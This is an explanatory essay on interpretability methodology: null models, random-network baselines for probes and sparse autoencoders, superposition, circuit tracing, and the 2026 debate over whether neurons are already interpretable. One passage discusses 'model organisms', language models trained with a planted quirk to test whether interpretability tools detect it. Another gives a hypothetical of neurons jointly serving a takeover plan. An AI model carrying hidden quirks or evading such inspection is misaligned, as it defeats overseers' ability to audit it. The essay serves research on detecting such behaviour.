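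This requires unusual interventions. To change the result for the first pair, a researcher has to fix the first part and also replace the rule by which the second part computes its value, rather than just set some activations and let the circuit run. Geiger and colleagues ask whether we would want to say that such a circuit implements the algorithm. A theory of representation could exclude such a circuit by requiring that a variable correspond to a state of the system rather than to a change in its rules.

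Geiger and colleagues recognise that such a theory faces a circularity. On many accounts, an internal state represents something because of the role it plays in the system's computation. But researchers identify that role by mapping the system onto an algorithm, and the theory was supposed to determine which mappings to allow. If they allow a permissive class of mappings, they will find more algorithms and hence more apparent representations.

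Choosing the map with the highest accuracy does not remove the circularity. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two objects match, except for one pair of different objects that it treats as a match. The ordinary algorithm fits this network almost perfectly, but a modified algorithm that counts the pair as a match fits it without exception. Under the modified algorithm, the network makes no mistake about the pair, because its internal state has the value it should. We can say that the network misrepresents the pair only if we prefer the ordinary algorithm, which is simpler, despite its lower accuracy. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms may better predict what a system will do, which researchers can test on new inputs.

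## Would the method report structure in a network that has learned nothing?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal significantly predicted the emotional situations. A dead fish can't respond to photographs, so the analysis was at fault. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts this study and proposes that interpretability researchers run their whole analysis on a null model, a system they know lacks the structure in question. If the null model scores as well as the trained network, the trained network's score is no evidence of that structure. For example, flexible alignment maps scored 100% even on untrained language models.

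### A random network that appears to encode sentiment

The paper's equivalent of the dead salmon is a copy of BERT with random weights. The researchers ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. In every layer, they averaged the hidden states over each sentence and found the main directions along which these averages varied. Positions along some of these directions correlated significantly with whether the review was positive or negative. A probe trained on the same hidden states also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

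The correlations, like the salmon result, come from running many tests without correcting for their number. At the usual 5% level, a test on pure noise gives a significant result one time in 20, so 200 tests would produce about ten false discoveries. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of 200 correlations would need a p-value of at most 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The researchers left out any correction on purpose and do not expect their correlations to survive one.

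No such correction will account for a probe that does much better than chance, but a probe can also beat chance on an untrained network. A network with random weights still gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different activations, and some of this difference remains after averaging over a sentence, so a probe can learn which differences go with praise. The hidden states do carry information about sentiment, but it comes from the words in the input rather than from anything the network has learned. To find out what training added, researchers have to compare the probe's accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on randomised ones, rather than with chance.

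The paper turns this comparison into a test. The researcher randomises the network B times, repeats the analysis each time and calculates

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 null models matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 null models for each.

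| Task | Trained network against guessing | Trained network against null models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews, BERT | Much better in every layer | Not significantly better in any layer |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Better in every layer | Significantly better only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160M | Much better | Significantly better in the last layers |

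BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, despite the result in the first row. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a review's sentiment is so easy to predict from single words that training can add little. As the researchers note, a task that a probe cannot solve from the tokens alone would make a useful contrast.

For the geographical task, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average location and 1 is perfect. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, although by the end the gap was about 25 standard deviations. A difference can therefore be highly statistically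 significant even when most of the information the probe reads was already in the embeddings.

### Choosing a null model

Randomising the embeddings too would have tested whether training produced the geographical information at all, rather than whether the layers added to it. The paper lists several null models, which support different conclusions.

| Null model | What a better score for the trained network suggests |
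|---|---|
| All weights random | Training contributed to the result |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | The layers add something to the embeddings |
| One block of layers re-initialised | The result depends on what that block learned |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The result depends on something learned later |
| Randomly rotated hidden states | The result depends on particular neurons or axes |
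| Shuffled labels | The method is not merely fitting arbitrary labels |

The null also has to suit the method. Rotating the hidden states is a good check on a claim about single neurons, but it is useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can undo the rotation and score just as well. Many of these checks need no retraining and at most one extra run of the network per input.

Beating a null model is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. The adding network computed b + c, but it scored 40% when researchers tested it for a + b. A random network would rarely output the predicted sum, so even this wrong hypothesis would easily beat the null model.

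The paper accordingly treats false discoveries in random networks as only part of a wider problem. It distinguishes four types of failure.

| Failure | Meaning | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the sample, random seed or settings, or the researcher has not corrected for multiple tests | Corrections and estimates of uncertainty |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | Report the remaining error |
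| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Report all of them, restrict the permitted explanations or add more telling interventions |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | For example, a probe's accuracy serves as evidence that the network computes a property | Null models and more careful claims |

The random BERT combines the first failure with the last. The paper regards non-identifiability as the deepest of the four, and a null model does not solve it. Its recommended steps for reporting a study cover all four:

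1. State the behaviour and inputs under study, the permitted explanations, the questions they should answer and the measure of error.
2. Report how much error the chosen explanation leaves.
3. Say whether the evidence supports one explanation or a whole class, and report the class if it does not single one out.
4. Estimate how much the result varies across seeds, datasets and choices of analysis.
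5. Compare the result with explicit null models.
6. Say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain.

The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

### Saliency maps

Random networks had already served as a check on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of trained classifiers layer by layer and compared the maps before and after. They also trained classifiers on randomly permuted labels. Maps based on the plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, barely changed when the weights were randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a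 program that marks outlines without using the classifier. With two other methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights, so someone judging by eye could have missed that the signs of the values no longer matched the original map.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome depends on the images. Its tests used images with more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, and classifiers that had learned to name one or the other. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so it passed. Similar results from a trained and a random network can mean either that a method ignores what the network has learned or that the input leaves little room for the results to differ.

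### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by whether its features make sense to a reader. To automate this judgement, they show a language model some text on which a feature is active and ask for a description. They then score how well the model can use the description to recognise other places where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high scores depend on the transformer having learned anything.

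They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings;
- the model at the start of training;
- the trained model with a new random vector in place of every token's embedding, so that a word looked different each time it occurred.

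Llama-3.1-70B described 100 features from each SAE and then judged whether highlighted tokens activated them. The scores for the trained and randomised versions were similar, and in the largest model they overlapped. Only the last version, which Heap and colleagues included as a control, scored near chance. The randomised versions scored relatively poorly in the smallest models, but the gap was narrower in larger ones. The randomised versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control in how well their SAEs reconstructed the hidden states.

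The description score was also a poor guide to the SAE's quality. For Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE restricted to a small dictionary and four active features per token. It reconstructed the hidden states much worse than the standard SAE, but its features got similar description scores.

They offer two explanations for the scores on random models. One is that text already has the structure that SAEs look for, and random layers preserve it. Suppose an input vector x is a sum of a few directions out of many, so x = Dz, where D contains the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

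Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can still find them. The other explanation is that a random network makes its input sparser. When Heap and colleagues passed unstructured noise through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely as when the input had sparse structure. The researchers found some support for both explanations but did not determine which matters more.

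The features themselves did differ. In one random model, a feature was active on the token "Stark", whether it came from "Starkville", a company called Stark Raving Solutions or Tony Stark. The automatic description read it as a feature for people or entities with authority over something. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p ln p

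Here p is a token's share of the feature's total activation. H is 0 for a feature that responds to only one token and about 2.1 for one that responds equally to eight. H rose in later layers of the trained models, as we would expect if their features became more abstract, but stayed low in the random models.

A high H alone does not show that a feature represents a learned concept, because features in the control also responded to many unrelated tokens. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. Heap and colleagues conclude that an average description score can fail to distinguish features that represent a learned concept from features that respond to a single word. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained networks.

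Another way to tell them apart is to train the SAE repeatedly. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, varying only their random starting weights. About 52% of features had a close match in at least 95% of the other SAEs. When they repeated this on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of these stable features fell sharply, though description scores could still be high.

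### Randomising the autoencoder

The null models so far remove what the transformer has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained transformer and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder contains the features' directions. The table gives their results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant feature, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing score is higher if changing features alters one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language.

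| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept close to random directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Encoder fixed at random weights | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The claim by Korznikov and colleagues that these baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong. In their significance tests, which covered three layers from two models, the fully trained SAEs did better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

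The baseline with the best editing score is also less random than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this SAE had considerable room to learn. The probing result is harder to dismiss, because completely fixed random directions achieved 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the network uses.

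Some measures even give untrained baselines higher scores than trained models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared three measures on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. One of them, CKNNA, gave an untrained sparse autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones.

### Systems whose structure is known

Researchers can use a null model to expose false discoveries, but they need a system they already understand to test whether a method would find structure that is really there. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. They used a simulation of the chip detailed enough to run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

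Researchers disabled each of a processor's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked which of three games would still start. Disabling 1,565 of them made no difference, and disabling 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected some games but not others. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needed would still be part of something basic, such as a circuit for adding numbers. The experiment would correctly show that the game needed it, but calling it a Donkey Kong transistor would misdescribe its role. An analysis of the wiring grouped together transistors that store the processor's state, but it also suggested several types of transistor on a chip that has only one physical type.

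Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation. Circuit studies come closer to this by comparing inputs that differ in one respect. The analogy is also imperfect because the processor runs different games by reading different programs with the same wiring, whereas a trained network's abilities are in its weights.

Transformers with known algorithms are a closer comparison. The compiler Tracr produces them by translating a written program into a transformer's weights. Search methods have recovered a compiled circuit perfectly under a suitable ablation, and compiled circuits passed the strict tests that the published circuits for GPT-2 small failed. This may be because the GPT-2 circuits are incomplete, or because the tests require a tidiness that trained networks lack.

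Compiled networks are unusually tidy because the compiler gives each variable its own place, which training need not do. InterpBench addresses part of this objection with transformers that were trained, rather than compiled, to follow known circuits. On a model of this kind in the MIB benchmark, exact patching did worse than random scores, a failure that nobody could have detected without knowing the correct circuit. But a network trained to follow a prescribed circuit may still be organised differently inside from one that learns freely.

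How well SAEs recover known features from artificial data can depend heavily on how the data is constructed. Heap and colleagues generated vectors from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, and SAEs with suitable settings recovered the features almost perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions. Three of their four SAE designs then explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one of them, BatchTopK, found only 3. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs 7–9%. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where versions with random parts were again competitive with the fully trained one.

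A method that fails on a simple built system probably has a real weakness, provided the system has the kind of structure the method is meant to find. Success on such a system is harder to generalise. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examines "model organisms", language models that researchers have given a known quirk, and finds that the results of interpretability methods depend strongly on how the quirk was trained in. In one experiment, researchers looked for SAE features related to the quirk on prompts chosen to bring it out, and compared each model with its ancestor from before the quirk training. All five models with a quirk about military submarines rose above the noise level on both measures. Only one of the models with a quirk about Italian food did so, and on only one measure.

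The experiment also shows why model organisms need their own null models. Without the comparison to an ancestor, the original model exceeded the noise level on the same prompts, even though it had neither quirk.

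## Are features found in the network or imposed by the method?

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they believe single neurons are the wrong units for understanding a network. This belief comes from an observation about neurons and a theory that explained it. In October 2026, one of the researchers who helped establish both argued that the field had misread the evidence.

### Neurons that respond to several things

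Barez and colleagues give two conditions that would justify saying a neuron stands for a single concept, such as "blue". Its activation should be large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing the activation should move the model's output towards or away from things connected with blue.

Many neurons fall well short of this. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two from the image classifier ResNet50. One responds strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and the other to clock faces, tall birds that walk on the ground, and combination locks. The best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. It responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

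Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, but whether a neuron fits that description depends partly on the researcher's concepts. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cats and dogs. It has one meaning for someone who thinks in terms of mammals and two for someone who thinks in terms of species. The classification also depends on which inputs the researcher examines and how they evaluate the responses.

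### The superposition hypothesis

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that polysemantic neurons result from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly. A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If features are sparse, meaning each is present in only a few inputs, two overlapping features will rarely be present together and interfere.

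To test the idea, they trained toy networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer neurons and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx  and  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features, h the hidden state and x′ the reconstruction. W and b are learned numbers, and ReLU turns negative totals into zero. With five features and two hidden neurons, what the network stored depended on how rare the features were. When every feature was always present, it stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

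An example with two features and one neuron shows the trade-off. Let the neuron's activation be h = x₁ − x₂, and reconstruct x₁ as the positive part of h and x₂ as the positive part of −h. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, then h is 0.8 and the reconstruction is exact. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, then h is 0.3, and the reconstruction wrongly gives 0.3 and 0.

Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and then takes any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The average squared error is

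- p²/3 if the neuron stores both features;
- p/3 − p²/4 if it stores one and the network always guesses the average of the other.

For p = 0.1, the error is about 0.003 with the neuron shared and 0.031 without sharing, so sharing makes the error about ten times smaller. For p = 1, the error is about 0.33 with sharing and 0.08 without, so sharing is worse.

Elhage and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce superposition in toy networks when the data contain more sparse features than the network has neurons. They had built the data, so they knew what the features were and how often each occurred. Nobody has this information for a real network. Researchers infer that superposition also occurs in real networks because text involves far more concepts than a model has neurons, most of these concepts are absent from any given sentence, and many neurons look polysemantic, as they would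 under superposition.

Other things would produce it too. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways for a neuron to be polysemantic without superposition. The simplest is that the features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons. The study of grammatical number gives an example with three neurons and three concepts. One system encodes "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). After a change of coordinates, the codes are (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1). Every neuron now responds to all three concepts, although there are no more concepts than neurons. (These new directions aren't at right angles, but a rotation would mix the neurons' meanings in the same way.)

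The outputs stay the same only if the later weights undo the change, which they can't do if a function like ReLU acts on each neuron separately in between. Such functions therefore make networks somewhat more likely to align features with neurons, though not enough to prevent polysemantic neurons. The post's other two possibilities are that the network encodes features non-linearly, and that it represents combinations without having separate features. A researcher can't determine which of these explanations is right just by finding a polysemantic neuron, and an SAE is designed for one of them, superposition.

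### What a sparse autoencoder builds in

An SAE turns a hidden state h into a list of feature activations, z, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

z = ReLU(Eh + c)  and  ĥ = Dz + d

Training adjusts E, c, D and d to minimise

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active features. Each column of D, usually fixed at length 1, is the direction of one feature. The researcher chooses the penalty strength λ and the number of columns, which is usually much larger than the number of neurons. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

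The equation for ĥ assumes that a hidden state is a sum of directions. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread points out that the usual definition of linear representation combines two separate claims, one of which is that every feature is one-dimensional. An SAE depends on that claim because it gives each feature a single direction. If a model places the days of the week on a circle, the SAE can only cover the circle with several separate features, and someone reading the dictionary may not notice that they form a circle.

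The penalty can also change which features appear. Suppose a network represents "dog" and "poodle" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 when a poodle is mentioned. An SAE with a separate feature for each incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 (times λ). A single feature that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same hidden state with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41 (times λ). The SAE therefore gets a lower loss from what researchers call feature absorption, where its "dog" feature stays inactive on poodles even though the network represents a poodle as a dog.

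Dictionary size also affects which features an SAE finds. When Anthropic researchers trained SAEs of different sizes on a small language model in 2023, one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in a larger dictionary, an effect known as feature splitting. Reconstruction error cannot show whether the network has one base64 feature or three, because a larger dictionary normally reconstructs better in either case.

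In 2025, Sai Sumedh Hindupur and colleagues showed that each sparse autoencoder (SAE) design makes assumptions about the geometry of concepts. A ReLU feature switches on when a weighted sum passes a threshold, so it works for concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. A TopK SAE uses the same number of features for every input, although some concepts need more dimensions than others. When data violated a design's assumptions, the SAE failed to recover the concepts. Two researchers studying the same network may therefore report different features because they used different SAE designs.

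Even SAEs of the same design can learn different features. Also in 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that 30% of features were shared between runs. TopK SAEs were less consistent than those trained with a penalty. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up hidden states rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. An SAE's starting weights don't affect the language model, so whatever changes with them can't be a fact about the model. Features that recur are better candidates for facts about the model, but recurrence may also reflect assumptions that all the runs share.

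The main argument for SAEs is that they don't require researchers to know what they are looking for. A probe or an interchange intervention can only find a property that someone has thought to test. Samuel Marks and colleagues made this argument in 2025 using circuits made of SAE features. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They then read descriptions of the features the classifier relied on and removed those related to gender. After retraining, the classifier did about as well on balanced data as one trained on balanced data from the start.

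This is an advantage, and the classifier's improvement is independent evidence that the features were useful. But while an SAE removes the need for a hypothesis about what the features mean, it still needs one about their form. SAEs have also done poorly on benchmarks, including MIB, where their features located variables no better than ordinary neurons did. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva object that SAEs learn their directions from scratch and often do poorly in causal tests, so they build features from groups of neurons instead.

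SAEs have nevertheless found features that studying single neurons had missed. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied them to the early layers of the classifier that contains the cat-and-car neuron. Researchers already knew of neurons that detect curves at various orientations, with gaps between those orientations. The SAE found additional curve detectors that filled gaps, and it split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. The new curve detectors carry extra weight as evidence because the gaps had indicated what was missing even before anyone trained the SAE.

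### Reading a substitute model

A list of features doesn't show how a network computes one feature from another. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, addresses this by replacing the model's MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same hidden state. In Anthropic's version, each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

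This substitute predicts the same next token as the original model only about half the time. Researchers therefore correct it for each prompt they study. They add the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoders' prediction, and they copy the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the original output. With the copied values held fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

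contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

Researchers drop the weak connections, group similar features and draw the rest as a graph. When a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph runs from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

The graph describes the substitute, so researchers check it by perturbing the original model. When they suppress the Texas features in its hidden states and add California features, the model answers "Sacramento". The report that a language model plans its rhymes is based on the same combination of graphs and perturbations.

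Only the perturbation counts as evidence, because the corrections guarantee that the two outputs match exactly. The graph can't explain why attention heads attend to particular positions, since their attention patterns are copied. Even a successful perturbation shows only that certain directions have the predicted effect in the original model. The transcoder still determines the boundaries between features, and a perturbation could work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as with a parasite feature. One way to look for such errors is to trace a circuit whose mechanism is already known, as Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does.

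It is also unclear whether researchers need a substitute. In November 2025, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, built circuits directly from MLP neurons. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on the subject–verb agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues had used. On questions about cities, states and capitals, small sets of neurons encoded steps such as mapping a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

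### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. In his 15 October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the standard evidence for superposition, and that most neurons in modern networks are understandable as they are.

Cammarata's first example is the cat-and-car neuron. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes his account of looking again at a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and asking what single thing they might have in common. He decided it was a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata reports more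 than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised his essay on 30 October to clarify that the cat-and-car neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature that connects them.

In the second example, a circuit from the 2020 paper, a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. Cammarata argues that if this were superposition, later neurons should recover the car feature from that combination, but none of them does. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure superposition predicts.

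His retraining experiments are more informative, because the two theories predict different results. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. When he used a more modern architecture with the same size and training data, 99–100% were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the neurons of smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. Superposition suggests that a network short of neurons would instead have single neurons that respond to unrelated things. How far these results count against superposition depends on who judges whether a neuron is interpretable and how strictly, and results from an image classifier may not hold for language models.

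Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron acquires new responses related to its existing ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these responses would call the neuron polysemantic.

This explanation needs evidence from training. A clever person can connect almost any two things given enough intermediate links, so a plausible chain proves little by itself. A researcher can check whether a neuron acquired its responses in that order by examining copies of the network saved at different points in training. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow this way and that the pattern held wherever he looked. He did not have that evidence when he first suggested the idea in 2021.

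### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's numbers attracted the most attention. An audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he has since returned to that model and found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

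| Figure | What the researchers examined | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | All 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL | Activations predicted from a written description had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the real ones |
| About 70% (2026) | 500 neurons of GPT-2 XL | One main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Neuron poles of Qwen3-32B | One main job, possibly with related offshoots |

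Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Using the 70% figure instead removes the difference between models, and with 500 neurons its sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. But the criterion still changed. A neuron can have one main meaning even if no short description predicts its activations well, so some of the increase would have appeared without better understanding. Scoring the new descriptions by the 2023 method would show how much.

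Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it, and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its responses that seemed unrelated occurred just before the word "boat", a pattern the auditing tool didn't show because it covered only earlier text. He recommends treating the percentage as a rough guide and says the reasons things share a neuron matter more.

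### The objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". If a neuron with related offshoots still counts as having a single meaning, the result depends on how broadly someone interprets "related".

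His other objection would apply even if the 90% figure were right. According to Hindustan Times, he argues that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks, and describing each neuron separately would not reveal this.

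*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports two more sceptical views. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't directly contradict each other, because a person can know the main job of most neurons and still not know how the model produces a particular answer.

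A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), made the claims easier to test. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the circuits they took part in. Most neurons had one such group, or one that mattered far more than the others. The paper is more cautious than the essay and says that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

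inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first experiment on 23 models. The share of neurons needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9% fell as models got larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left out the shared expert, which processes every token. With that included, their model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Even if every one of those neurons is easy to describe, an account of how the model chose one word could involve hundreds of thousands of them.

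A neuron's meaning also depends on whether researchers look at what activates it or at what it does. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines these contributions. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to questions about password cracking and about the Gospels, which looks like an arbitrary mixture. In both cases it adds "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap estimate that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

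This is good evidence that a mixed set of inputs doesn't imply a mixed output, but it doesn't show that the neuron has one meaning in every sense. The neuron also activates on passages from the Gospels, so anyone using it to detect password cracking will still get false positives.

### Testing a description chosen after the fact

Cammarata found the V shape by looking at images he already knew activated the neuron. A description chosen this way is bound to fit those images, but it can still be wrong. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT and looked for a common theme. They often found a clear one, but when they repeated the search with sentences from another dataset, the same neuron seemed to have a different theme. The same happened with directions that combine many neurons. Each dataset contained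 only a narrow range of possible sentences, so the top examples had things in common that had little to do with the neuron.

The obvious safeguard is to use the description to predict responses to new inputs, especially inputs for which rival descriptions give different predictions. "V shapes" and "cats and cars" both predict a response to a cat's pointed face. Only "V shapes" predicts a response to the corner of a pool table, and the neuron does respond to it. The opposite test uses a cat or a car without a V shape. If the neuron responds to these too, the V shape is only part of what it detects. The October revision makes this test more important. A researcher could also edit a photograph so that the outline changes but the animal stays recognisable.

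Tigges and colleagues ran several tests on descriptions written by AI agents. In one, a language model used a neuron's description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This is less demanding than it sounds. If 100 of 100,000 passages activate a neuron, and the model misjudges 5% of those and 5% of the rest, it will correctly pick out 95 passages and wrongly pick out 4,995. Random text is also easier to reject than passages that almost fit the description.

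Another test in the paper had a model write new text from each neuron's description. The text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only summarised accidental features of the examples would be unlikely to produce such text. However, this test gives evidence about a neuron's strongest responses and can miss others. One neuron in the paper responds to Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes, which text about Colorado would not reveal.

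A description can also fit its examples but be far too broad. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) took sets of tokens that activate several SAE features at once and used rules to describe them. It then worked backwards from each rule to the features that covered every token the rule accepted. One rule described a set as farming terms, but working backwards from it led to a feature for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese. On average, only 19% of the tokens found this way fitted the rule.

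Interventions test whether the description captures what the rest of the network uses. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron's strong activations and put in values that a model had predicted from the description alone. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The result would have been poor if the descriptions had been wrong about how strongly the neuron is active at each token, which matching a label to some pictures doesn't test.

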